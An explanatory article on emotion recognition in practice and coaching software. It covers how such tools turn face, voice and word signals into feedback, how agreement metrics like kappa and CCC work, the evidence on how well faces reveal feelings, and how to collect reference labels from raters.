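# Emotion recognition from faces, voices and words in feedback to learners

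## What these tools do and how their accuracy is measured

Emotion recognition, also called affect recognition, means estimating a person's emotions from signals that others can see or hear, chiefly the face, the voice and the choice of words. It belongs to affective computing, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1990s. In recent years companies have built it, or something close to it, into software for practising talks, job interviews, sales calls and difficult conversations. The learner, who may be a student, trainee, employee or private user, records an attempt, and the software comments on how it came across.

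Some of those comments describe behaviour that anyone could check against the recording, such as speaking pace, while others name an emotion. Naming an emotion requires much more evidence than counting words, and the tools' makers do not always distinguish the two kinds of comment.

### From the recording to the message

Joan, an invented learner, is a hospital pharmacist who has applied to lead her team. She opens a practice tool on her laptop, and a synthetic interviewer asks about a time she disagreed with a colleague. She talks for 90 seconds about a doctor who dismissed her query about a dose.

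The webcam and microphone produce a video file, and the software first has to find Joan's face in it. This step can go wrong. *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, published in Emotion Researcher, gives an example in which a face of Abraham Lincoln elsewhere in a cluttered scene confused the face detector. A family photograph on the wall behind Joan could cause the same problem. According to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for an earlier version of the software the company sells to developers, its detector sometimes found faces in shadows and reflections, and sometimes counted one person as two after the light changed.

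Next, the software extracts signals. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript with a time for every word. Joan spoke 240 words in 90 seconds, or 160 words a minute, and said "um" or "you know" seven times. Other programs trace the pitch and loudness of her voice, the direction of her head, and the movement of her brows and mouth. So far the output contains no emotion labels. According to *AI Coaching by the Numbers*, a guide from Bodyswaps, which makes role-play simulations, software counts some measures from the transcript and a model judges the rest against a rubric.

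Before a tool can judge Joan's emotion, its designer has to decide how much of the recording to judge at once. Hume AI's earlier service let developers choose between single words, sentences, stretches between pauses, and whole turns of a conversation. Its language model also used up to 50 preceding words or word fragments. The choice can affect the result, because "I told him he was wrong" sounds harsh by itself but much milder after an explanation that a patient was in danger.

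Then a model turns the signals into an emotion estimate. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of method. Researchers first designed the features by hand, one signal at a time, and combined them to predict an emotion category. Neural networks later learned their own features from labelled examples. The newest systems use a multimodal language model, a general AI model that takes images, sound or video as well as text and answers in words. A developer can ask such a model for a label, a number or a paragraph of explanation without building a new system for each. With every method, the estimate depends on reference labels, the human judgements or self-reports that people use to train or check a system.

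Many products mix these methods. Retorio, a Munich company that sells role-play coaching to large employers, runs its own models for vocal and visual signals and uses Google's and OpenAI's general models for other work. This matters to buyers because the components change, and accuracy figures for an old component are little evidence of how accurate its replacement is. For example, Hume AI closed its earlier service on June 14, 2026, and any tool that relied on it had to switch to something else.

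The last step is to write a message to the learner. Suppose the model gives irritation a score of 0.61 for a 12-second stretch of Joan's answer, and the designer has set the cut-off at 0.5. Joan reads, "You sounded irritated when you described your colleague." The message omits the score and the emotion with the second-highest score, which may have been determination at 0.58.

These tools often also compare the learner's performance with a benchmark. Retorio's *The science of AI coaching* describes one layer that recognises behaviour, another that predicts its effect on a simulated audience, and a third that compares the result with a benchmark of ideal behaviour. The benchmark can come from the customer's training administrator, Retorio's own standards for an industry or role, or recordings of the customer's top performers. The advice therefore depends on both an estimate and somebody's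 idea of a good performance, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

### Felt emotion, expression and impression

Whether the message to Joan is true depends on what it is about. Suppose Joan was nervous throughout and not at all annoyed with the doctor, whom she likes. She lowered her brows while she searched for the date of the incident, and she leaned in and spoke louder because she was worried about the microphone. An interviewer who watched the clip thought she was still angry about the whole affair.

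Joan's felt emotion, what she reports or experiences inwardly, was nervousness. Her expression, the observable behaviour with no claim about its cause, was lowered brows and a raised voice. The impression, the emotion that a particular audience attributes to her, was irritation. All three descriptions are correct, and each needs its own kind of reference label. For felt emotion, someone has to ask Joan. For expression, a trained observer can code her brows and a sound meter can record her volume. For the impression, a panel of people who resemble the audience she will face has to judge her, and a different panel may give a different answer, just as a second interviewer might have found her determined.

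The message "you sounded irritated" is easiest to defend as a description of the impression Joan gave. She will probably hear it as a claim about her feelings, and either reject it ("I wasn't") or, worse, believe it.

Researchers define emotion recognition tasks by different targets. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, facial expression recognition aims to identify observable expressions and the emotional qualities that go with them. Physiological emotion recognition uses signals such as heart activity and brain waves to identify the state a person experiences. Its labels come from participants' reports or from the material experimenters showed them to provoke an emotion. A practice tool has a webcam, a microphone and sometimes a headset, so it is poorly equipped to identify felt emotion. How much that matters depends on how far the three targets differ in practice.

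### What the products report

Yoodli's *Interview Preparation* lists structure, clarity, conciseness, pacing and filler words as the areas in which learners get feedback. GeekWire's *What if you could simulate a difficult interview or conversation*, from 2023, describes a mock interview in which Yoodli's chief executive, Varun Puri, acted nervous to demonstrate the software. It counted ten "um"s, measured his pace at 180 words a minute against a recommended 170, and rewrote one of his answers. A human viewer might have wrongly concluded that he felt nervous, but the counts were correct whether or not he did.

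Behaviour measures of this kind are common in commercial tools. Microsoft's *Rehearse your slide show with Speaker Coach* lists pace, pitch, filler words, wordiness and reading aloud from the slide, all for English only. Thompson's *VR Public Speaking Practice* (2026) describes VirtualSpeech, which puts the learner in front of a virtual audience and gives feedback on pace, filler words, volume and how easy the speech is to follow, along with a heatmap of where the speaker looked. The eye-contact measure works only with a headset.

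Even these measures depend on a judgement about what good speaking looks like. Thompson analysed 8,991 practice speeches by 1,379 people and found an average eye-contact score of 3.3 out of 10 in virtual meeting rooms, against 6.0 in virtual theatres. She suggests that speakers with a few people close by tend to look at one person or at their slides. That may be so, though the comparison does not control for who used which room. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because it rewards a gaze spread across the whole room, which suits a theatre better than a small table. Pace has the same problem. The median in Thompson's data was 112 words a minute, which she considers slow, while Yoodli advised Puri in 2023 to speak at 170. Joan spoke at 160 words a minute in her recording, but that count cannot show whether she should change her pace.

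Retorio is harder to classify. It gives learners scores for Confidence, Active Listening and Empathy, which sound like judgments about their state of mind. The Confidence score combines how often the learner uses hedges such as "I think" and "kind of", how often they use filler words, and a measure of "presence" that includes gesture, eye contact, pace and pitch. The Empathy score draws on facial expression, posture, the sentiment of the words, and vocal qualities including jitter and shimmer, which are tiny irregularities in the pitch and loudness of a voice. The software also flags moments when words, voice and body do not match. Retorio says its feedback predicts how the other person is likely to perceive the learner, grouped under warmth and competence. In answer to a question about the EU's AI Act, it states that the system does not interpret or deduce inner emotional states.

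Retorio's maker describes it as estimating the impressions people make, which is reasonable for salespeople. But a sales trainee who gets a low Empathy score is unlikely to read it as a comment on pitch modulation, so a buyer should check how the screen words the result as well as how the maker describes the tool.

Other companies name emotions outright. Hume AI sells a component, not a finished coach, and lists interviews and coaching among its uses. Its demonstration shows four seconds of speech with the scores "Interest 0.52" and "Joy 0.32", and a frame of video with "Concentration 0.44" and "Doubt 0.16". The company marks both examples as illustrative. In December 2026 its *Expression Measurement API* offered 413 expression names for speech and 48 for faces, plus 190 names for vocal qualities and 27 for visible facial descriptions. The November version of the API's guide listed 415 expression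 names for speech. A coaching tool that tracks a learner's progress over a year should use its own short, fixed list of words, because the API's list may change during that time.

According to the November guide, every score is a probability from 0 to 1. Hume AI's FAQ for the earlier service was more specific. A score reflects how likely an average human perceiver is to use that emotion word for the expression, and is "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". So "Interest 0.52" estimates how an average perceiver would describe the expression, not how interested the speaker was, and the audience Joan has to convince may perceive it differently.

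Some developers go further and claim to detect what speakers actually feel. The maker of *Creator Voice*, a voice-coaching app, promises in its App Store listing to "detect genuine vs performed emotion" in a user's speech. Supporting this claim would require recordings of speakers whose real feelings were independently known, and evidence that the voice alone distinguishes sincere speakers from actors. A phrase such as "research-grade acoustic analysis" is not evidence that the app can do this.

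### Categories and scales

Hume's word list is a very long version of the older of two ways to describe emotion, sorting it into categories. The best-known set, from the psychologist Paul Ekman, is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Most of these are of little use in an interview. Five of the six are unpleasant or neutral, and none fits a candidate who is keen, hesitant, bored or a bit flustered. A system restricted to the six has to assign Joan's lowered brows to one of them, and anger is the obvious choice. Mikels' model, another set that Wu and colleagues describe, divides pleasant emotions more finely into amusement, awe, contentment and excitement, but it was developed from people's responses to pictures and was never meant for conversation.

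The alternative is to place an emotion on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. James Russell's circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle on these two axes, so excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ widely in arousal. Joan's 12 seconds might be rated mildly unpleasant and fairly activated. That cautious rating is probably right whether she was irritated or nervous. The method's weakness is that anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, and a learner would want to know which of them she conveyed. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much a person feels in control rather than controlled by someone else, which distinguishes anger from fear.

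A single product can report emotion in several ways. MorphCast, which sells emotion analysis of video, offers valence, arousal, Ekman's six emotions and 98 finer affects in one report. If all of these come from the same few facial movements, they are not separate evidence, and an error in reading the face will affect all of them.

Categories give a learner a word she can act on, and scales preserve degree and commit to less. They also need different accuracy scores.

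### How to score agreement

Retorio advertises accuracy above 95% for its verbal models and for facial expressions, above 90% for predicting impressions and, further down the same page, over 80% for vocal analysis. The company does not name the metric there or say how common each category was in the test. To support using several signals, it claims that communication is 55% visual, 38% vocal and 7% words, and concludes that multimodal models are up to 14 times more powerful than verbal ones (14 is roughly 100 divided by 7). The split comes from Albert Mehrabian's laboratory work in the 1960s, in which people judged liking from single spoken words and photographs of faces. It does not show how much words matter in an interview answer, where they carry the content.

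A percentage alone can be misleading. For example, two people might each watch 100 clips of learners and mark every clip as "irritated" or "not irritated".

| | Rater B: irritated | Rater B: not irritated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: irritated | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A: not irritated | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 clips, so observed agreement is 0.80. But both of them say "not irritated" most of the time, and two people with that habit would often agree without watching the clips at all. Each says "irritated" for a fifth of the clips. By luck they would coincide on "irritated" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and on "not irritated" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the raters achieved:

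kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The kappa for these two raters was a little more than a third. The table shows that at least one of them called 30 clips irritated, but both did so for only ten of those.

Kappa depends on how common the emotion is, so it is risky to compare kappas from different collections of clips. If the raters had agreed that 40 clips were irritated and 40 were not, and had split the remaining 20 as before, observed agreement would still be 0.80. Chance agreement would fall to 0.50, and kappa would rise to 0.60.

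The same arithmetic applies if Rater B is a piece of software and Rater A is the reference label, and the software's maker can advertise 80% accuracy. A broken system that never outputs "irritated" would also be 80% accurate, since 80 of the 100 clips are labelled "not irritated". Its kappa would be 0, which reveals the problem.

Macro-F1 also reveals the problem. For each category, F1 combines precision (the share of the system's reports that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds) into a single figure, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 figures for all the categories, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The working system has an F1 of 0.50 for "irritated" and 0.875 for "not irritated", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.69. The broken system has F1 figures of 0 and 0.89, which give a macro-F1 of 0.44.

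The false positive rate is the share of cases without the emotion in which the system reports it. Here Rater A found 80 clips free of irritation and the software flagged 10 of them, which gives 12.5%. For feedback to learners this is perhaps the most important number of all, and it looks harmless until one applies it to a single person. Suppose Joan's full session yields 60 clips, and a careful observer would find irritation in three. The software will flag about seven of the other 57, and it will catch one or two of the real ones. Around four in every five of the warnings that Joan reads will be false, from a system with an honest 80% accuracy on its test set. (The broken system, for its part, has a false positive rate of zero, so nobody should accept this figure without recall beside it.)

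Makers also quote the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with the emotion receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clip without it. Hume AI reports the highest overall AUC among 11 systems tested on 32 public datasets. This is evidence that the scores rank clips in a sensible order, and such a broad test is more informative than a percentage with no method attached. It does not show where a coaching tool should set its cut-off or how many false warnings would follow. In Hume's comparison for faces, its model agreed with expert intensity ratings better than its rivals did, but the test used synthetic faces, which differ from a learner's webcam picture.

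A system's kappa should also be compared with the kappa between the human raters. If two people who watch the same clips reach a kappa of only 0.375 with each other, a system that reaches 0.35 with either of them is doing about as well as a third person would. The main weakness is then the label itself, which a better model will not fix.

For valence and arousal, where the ratings are numbers on a scale, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. With x for the human ratings and y for the system's:

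CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The covariance in the numerator grows when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The denominator grows when their averages differ or when one set spreads more widely than the other. A CCC of 1 therefore requires the system's ratings to match people's in average and spread as well as in pattern, while an ordinary correlation of 1 requires only the same pattern.

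Suppose people rate the arousal in five clips as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One system returns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another returns 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. Both have an ordinary correlation of 1 with the human ratings and a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.8, but their errors would affect learners differently. The first system rates everyone a point too high, so it will tell calm learners that they seem worked up. The second pulls ratings towards the middle, so it is right about the average learner but understates the agitation of the one who most needed to hear about it.

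## Deciding whether to estimate feeling, expression or impression

Anyone who builds or buys a practice tool first has to decide whether it should estimate feeling, expression or impression, because that choice determines which answers count as correct. For Joan's 12 seconds, "irritated" is correct as the impression she made on one interviewer and wrong as her feeling, and it doesn't describe what her face and voice did.

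| Target | Who supplies the correct answer | Main weakness of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Felt emotion | The learner, by self-report | She may not notice, remember or admit what she felt |
| Expression | Trained coders, who record visible or audible behaviour | It leaves open what she felt and how anyone took it |
| Impression | People who resemble the intended audience | They disagree with one another |

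A vendor's accuracy figure applies to only one of these rows. A buyer can find out which by asking who supplied the labels and what question those people answered.

Researchers have found no firmer measure of felt emotion than self-report. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five researchers from different theoretical traditions, found no measure of the body or brain that tells one emotion from another in a way that later studies repeat. In anger, for instance, blood pressure can go up, go down or stay the same. So researchers who want to know what somebody felt usually ask, and accept that some people are unaware of their own state or cannot put it into words. Because even the best answer rests on someone's judgement, the reviewers prefer the term "agreement" to "accuracy".

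### How much a face tells about a feeling

A tool that detects a scowl and reports anger infers the emotional state from the movement, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. This requires the probability that a person is angry given that she scowls, which people often confuse with the probability that she scowls given that she is angry.

The reviewers set four conditions for inferring anger from a scowl. People must scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and seldom when they are not (specificity). Both must hold across studies, situations and populations, and there must be good grounds for believing that the people studied were angry. The reviewers count a reliability rate of 70% or more as strong evidence, 41% to 69% as moderate, 20% to 40% as weak and anything lower as no support.

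The evidence linking facial expressions to felt emotions is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of Ekman's six emotions that pooled 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across the emotions. The correlation between the strength of the facial movement and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31.

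The evidence on specificity is worse, because hardly any studies measured it. Most recorded how often an expression appeared with the emotion, but not how often it appeared without it. The cases that researchers did check are discouraging. In one field study, only 25 of 119 winning judo fighters produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. If the same holds for interviews, Joan will smile less at her laptop than at a person across a table, however she feels.

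*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, with similar results. On a scale where 1 would mean that the face always came with the emotion, their average co-occurrence was 0.13 when only complete expressions were counted and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The average correlation was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

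Suppose researchers divide a group of people into halves by how strongly they report an emotion, and again by how strongly their faces show it. If the two were unrelated, 50% of the people would land in the same half both times. With a correlation of 0.3 and bell-shaped scores, about 60% would.

Actors might do better, since their job is to make feelings easy to read. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given actors detailed situations to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. In the study, 839 people rated the written situations for 13 emotions, and three experts coded every facial movement in the photographs.

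The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, which Le Mau and colleagues say matches the pooled figure for people who are really angry. Half of all scowls appeared in scenes about something other than anger. When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenes, the predicted faces appeared no more often than before. The average share of those faces found in scenes that didn't match them rose from 58% to 77%, perhaps because intense scenes evoke several emotions at once.

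These are still photographs of people acting, so they show how skilled people choose to express an emotion and are only indirect evidence about people who have one. But they supply the number that most other studies lack, which makes it possible to work out how likely a scowl is to come from anger. Anger scenes made up 128 of the 604, so about 38 photographs showed a scowl with anger. About 38 more showed a scowl without it, which is about 8% of the 476 other scenes. If Joan's session yields 60 clips, she is angry in three of them, and she scowls at the actors' rates, she will scowl about once from anger and four to five times for other reasons. Only about one scowl in six would then come from anger, even with a flawless scowl detector. The share was half in the photographs because Schatz's scenes were about anger much more often than job interviews are.

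*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most direct test of the sort of software that practice tools use. Korean adults sat alone at a laptop and watched film clips chosen to produce joy, anxiety or sadness, with neutral clips for comparison. A webcam recorded their faces, a commercial program called iMotions scored the recordings, and the participants rated their own feelings from 0 to 9. Across 148 people, the correlation between facial score and self-report was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and a statistically insignificant 0.14 for sadness.

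The sad clips made viewers sad, with a median sadness rating of 7.3 out of 9. Yet the median score for negative expression was 0.18 during those clips and 0.17 during the neutral ones, on the study's logarithmic scale. The software agreed closely with a human rater about joyful faces (0.94, where 1 is perfect) and moderately about the rest (in the 0.70s), although that check used only one rater and 94 still frames. The mismatch therefore came mostly from faces not showing what people felt, rather than from the software misreading faces. The link between feeling and expression also differed between women and men. Women's faces scored higher for joy, although both groups reported about the same amount of it, so a tool that converted the score into enjoyment would have overrated the women's enjoyment relative to the men's.

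The researchers excluded ten other participants. Three were drowsy or kept covering their faces. The other seven had implausibly high scores, and a manual check found that the program had counted eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the resting shape of the lips as disgust. Excluding such people is reasonable in an experiment, but a practice tool cannot exclude its user. Someone with naturally large eyes would read after every session that she looked afraid.

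### What the other side has shown

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, accepts their pooled numbers but draws the opposite conclusion. It points out that the link is up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. It also argues that the true link is stronger, because their main analyses excluded studies that compared the same person at different moments and did not count amusement as happiness.

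Much of this disagreement is about what "reliably" means. The critics mean that the link between face and emotion is real and recurs, while Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that the facial expression usually accompanies the emotion. The critics are right in their sense, but a learner reading a message about one clip needs the link to be reliable in the second sense. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review that cites both camps, calls the link "weak and variable", which seems fair.

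The points about exclusions deserve more attention from tool makers. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013) reports that laboratory studies have found high agreement between amusement and smiling, but much less agreement between other emotions and their expressions. That might be useful in a tool for stand-up comedians, but job interviews involve little amusement. Comparing a person with herself is more promising. If the link between emotion and expression is stronger within one person than between people, a tool that learned Joan's usual face and reported departures from it should do better than one that compared her with strangers. Testing this hypothesis would require her self-reports over many sessions.

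Some researchers make the broader objection that the older studies looked for too few emotions. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, and asked them to describe their feelings with any of 34 emotion terms. They could predict at least 12 distinct kinds of reported feeling from the face, twice the traditional six. Some of the researchers work for Hume AI.

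When Cowen and colleagues averaged the expressions that each video drew from its viewers, they could predict the average reported feeling with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Their predictions from single reactions were only modestly accurate. Averaging across people cancels out personal quirks, and about 19 English-language participants responded to each video, but a practice tool has only Joan's own clips. Averaging those would not remove her quirks, because if she lowers her brows whenever she searches for a date, the habit is in all of them.

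After some people in pilot versions said that they had held back their reactions, the researchers told participants, "Use your face expressively," and asked them to react in ways that would let others understand their feelings. So the study measured how well faces show feelings when people are trying to show them, whereas candidates in interviews often try to hide them.

Evidence that facial expressions vary with the occasion is stronger, but it does not show what people feel. Bownds (2020) quotes a study which found that 16 patterns of facial expression accompanied the same kinds of event, such as weddings and sporting competitions, in 12 regions of the world. The result he quotes includes no reports of feelings, and he says it does not contradict Barrett.

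Faces carry information about more than six kinds of feeling, and the average facial expression of an audience can show roughly how a film made that audience feel. Barrett and colleagues never claimed that facial movements are meaningless. But their argument rules out inferring one person's feeling from one clip of that person's face, and the opposing evidence does not change that.

A designer who wants to know whether Joan was nervous can have the tool ask her, which takes one question on the screen. Describing her expression is also defensible, provided that the tool doesn't treat the description as evidence of what she felt. Barrett made this point in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, where she said that companies claiming to detect anger have algorithms that, under optimal circumstances, can "probably detect scowling".

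### Impressions vary from one viewer to the next

For most practice tools, the natural target is the impression a person makes, since interviewers and customers act on it. The evidence for using many emotion labels is also better for impressions. People reliably attribute 28 distinct emotions to expressions of the face and body and 24 to voices, according to Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*. But this consistency describes raters as a group, and individual raters disagree a great deal.

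Raters agreed less about the emotion in spontaneous speech than in acted speech in two collections of recordings that researchers use to train emotion software. Shamsi and Tahon (2022), in *Training Speech Emotion Classifier Without Categorical Annotations*, report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It was 0.23 for MSP-Podcast, a collection of spontaneous speech from podcasts, and 0.48 for IEMOCAP, a collection of dialogues performed by actors. Agreement about a learner's practice answer probably falls somewhere between the two, because the answer is her own speech but also a performance.

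Agreement was still mostly low when raters used scales instead of categories. Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.27 for arousal, 0.33 for valence and 0.21 for dominance in the podcasts. Agreement was good only for arousal in the acted speech, at 0.68.

Most developers then merge the ratings into one label, by majority vote for categories and by averaging for scales. Merging hides the clips on which raters reached no agreed label, which made up 19.4% of the podcast clips and 25% of the acted ones. Developers normally discard these clips. A system that matches the label on 70% of the remaining acted clips has therefore matched an agreed label on a little over half of all the acted clips. Joan's 12 seconds, which one person finds irritated and another determined, are the sort of clip that the test would have dropped.

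Merging also hides disagreement among raters. Suppose ten people watch Joan, and four call her irritated, three determined, two nervous and one neutral. The most common answer is "irritated", but six of the ten chose something else. Averaging ratings on a scale can even produce a value that nobody chose. If five people rate her valence as 2 out of 7 and five rate it as 6, the average is a neutral 4.

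Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, tried to keep the disagreement between raters. They trained a model on the podcast clips to predict the scores of 1,998 raters individually. For a new rater, they found the earlier rater whose predicted scores best matched a small sample of the new rater's ratings, then used the model's predictions for that earlier rater. This beat the other methods that needed no retraining. A coaching tool might one day use this approach to estimate how several interviewers would perceive the same answer. The raters in these collections were not interviewers, though, so someone would still have to collect ratings from people who are.

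Low agreement also changes what an accuracy figure means. Shamsi and Tahon note that new raters matched the official labels for IEMOCAP's four main emotions only 69% of the time. A system that scores higher does not necessarily understand speech better than people do, because it may have learned habits of the six raters who labelled the collection that an outsider does not share.

Even a system that predicts the average rating perfectly will miss any single rater's view by as much as that rater departs from the average. If we treat the alpha of 0.27 as the reliability of one rater, which is roughly right, the system's correlation with one person's arousal ratings can be at most the square root of 0.27, or 0.52. Joan will face only two or three interviewers, whose impressions may differ from the average of hundreds of raters.

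The same arithmetic shows how many raters a label needs. The reliability of the average of *k* raters is *k*r / (1 + (*k* − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rater. The last column gives the chance that nobody on a panel sees what one viewer in five would see.

| Raters per clip | Reliability of their average (r = 0.27) | Best correlation a system can reach with that average | Chance of missing an impression that one viewer in five has |
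|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1% |

### What the raters know, and which words they have

Raters also change their minds when they learn more. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) includes a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph makes it obvious that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

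Le Mau and colleagues measured the effect with the actors' photographs. One group rated the faces alone, and another rated the faces together with the written scenes. The earlier panel had rated the scenes alone. The combined ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). This was true for every emotion except anger.

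Raters for a practice tool will misjudge a learner if they lack context, as they would misjudge Williams, but if they have it, they may rate the story and ignore the delivery. For example, raters who know that Joan is describing a quarrel may report irritation however she tells it. The tool would then give her feedback on her choice of anecdote but present it as feedback on her manner.

The list of permitted answers also affects which emotion people see in a face. Barrett reports that when experimenters show a posed face and offer a few emotion words, Western participants choose the expected word about 85% of the time. When people can answer freely, their answers vary, and different people describe the same scowl as sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone. A short list raises agreement partly by removing other answers, so raters cannot describe Joan as "determined" if that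 word is not on the list.

### Collecting the reference labels

1. Write the target down as the question that people will answer. "How did this candidate come across to you?" asks for an impression. "What was she feeling?" asks strangers to guess at something only the learner can report.

2. Record the tool's own kind of learner doing the tool's own task, and keep the awkward recordings, including the poor light, the heavy make-up and the faces that score oddly at rest.

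3. For felt emotion, ask the learner straight after each answer and before she sees any feedback, which could colour what she reports. The Korean participants rated their feelings from screenshots after a run of eight blocks, several minutes after some of the clips. A practice tool can ask within seconds. Let her choose more than one word, or say that she does not know.

4. For expression, have two trained coders work independently and compare their results. Expert coders who use the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of numbered visible movements, approach a reliability of 0.80 for single movements after weeks of training, according to Barrett and colleagues. Give the coders no emotion words. "Brows lowered for four seconds" is a complete entry.

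5. For impressions, recruit people from the audience the learner will face. Joan's raters should be people who sit on hospital appointment panels. Her friends know her too well, and crowd workers, who are cheaper, may never have interviewed anyone. The raters should also share the audience's cultural background, since people from different cultures can read the same behaviour differently.

6. Let a small pilot group describe the clips in their own words, and build the fixed list from what they write. Include answers that are not emotions, such as "concentrating", as well as "nothing in particular". Allow several answers per clip.

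7. Show raters what the real audience would have: the question, then the whole answer, with sound, in order. For a sample of about 50 answers, give a second group only the transcript and a third group only the short clip. If the transcript group reports as much irritation as the group that saw everything, the irritation is in the story, and the tool should not blame the learner's face or voice for it.

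8. Use at least ten raters per clip, and twenty where the tool will tell learners something unwelcome. Even ten leave a wide margin. If four of ten raters see irritation, the share in the whole audience could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. For 200 answers of 90 seconds each, ten raters apiece means 50 hours of viewing before anyone has entered a rating, so the budget has to allow for it from the start.

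9. Keep every individual rating. Report the raters' agreement beside the system's score, and score the system against single raters as well as against their average. Leave the split clips in the test. For Joan's 12 seconds, the correct label is four irritated, three determined, two nervous and one neutral, and a good system should come close to that spread.

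## Estimating emotion from the face

Software can estimate emotion from a face in three ways. It can measure facial movements and look up the emotion they match, compare the whole picture with thousands of labelled ones, or pass the picture to a multimodal language model with a written question. Faces are unreliable evidence of feelings, so these methods can at most estimate how Joan's face would strike a viewer.

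### From a video frame to the word "happy"

The oldest method builds on the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and his colleagues developed. FACS describes an expression as a combination of 44 possible action units, each the visible effect of particular muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Human coders score the strength of each unit from 0 (absent) to 5 (maximum). Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, put the training at about 100 hours and the coding at up to two hours per minute of video, so software that can do the coding overnight is appealing.

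Suppose Joan smiles at the end of her answer, and a program processes one frame of the smile. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Step | Output for this frame | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the face | A box around Joan's face | Anyone who looks at the picture |
| Locate landmarks | Several hundred points, including both lip corners | Anyone who sees the points laid over the picture |
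| Score action units | Lip corners raised (12): 0.71. Cheeks raised (6): 0.45. Others near 0 | A trained FACS coder |
| Match the pattern to an emotion | "Happy": 0.88 | A panel of viewers, if the claim is about the impression she made |

The action units describe where Joan's face has moved, and a coder could check them against the same frame. The program then infers "happy" from a convention that raised cheeks and raised lip corners together mean happiness. If Joan smiled out of politeness, or from relief that the question was over, the program would produce the same scores and the same word.

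FACS separates the description of facial movements from their interpretation, but commercial programs often display the two side by side. FaceReader, a program from the Dutch company Noldus that many researchers use, gives both emotion labels and action-unit scores. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, note that version 10 locates 468 landmarks but reportedly takes the emotion label from the image of the face itself. If so, the action units on the screen are not the reason for the label beside them. A buyer whose tool explains "you looked happy" with "your cheeks were raised" should ask the supplier whether the program actually used the cheek movement to choose the label.

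Inferences from the face can go well beyond a single emotion word. In *Overconfident, but angry at least*, Kasek, Sepsi and Lázár (2025) filmed 35 Hungarian adults listening to literary readings and analysed the recordings with FaceReader. They grouped its "angry" and "disgusted" scores as hostility, and concluded that anger and hostility were typical of people who overrated their own memory. But lowering the brows to follow a difficult text may well raise the "angry" score too. A practice tool that made the same inferences could mistake a learner's concentration for anger and comment on her character.

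### How accurately software reads the movements

To test FaceReader 7, Skiendziel and colleagues filmed 80 young adults copying reference photographs of Ekman's six emotions. The participants practised in front of a mirror and repeated any expression that fell short, with corrections from a certified FACS trainer or an experimenter whom the trainer had instructed. Certified coders then scored a still from each of the 480 clips, and the researchers compared those scores with the software's.

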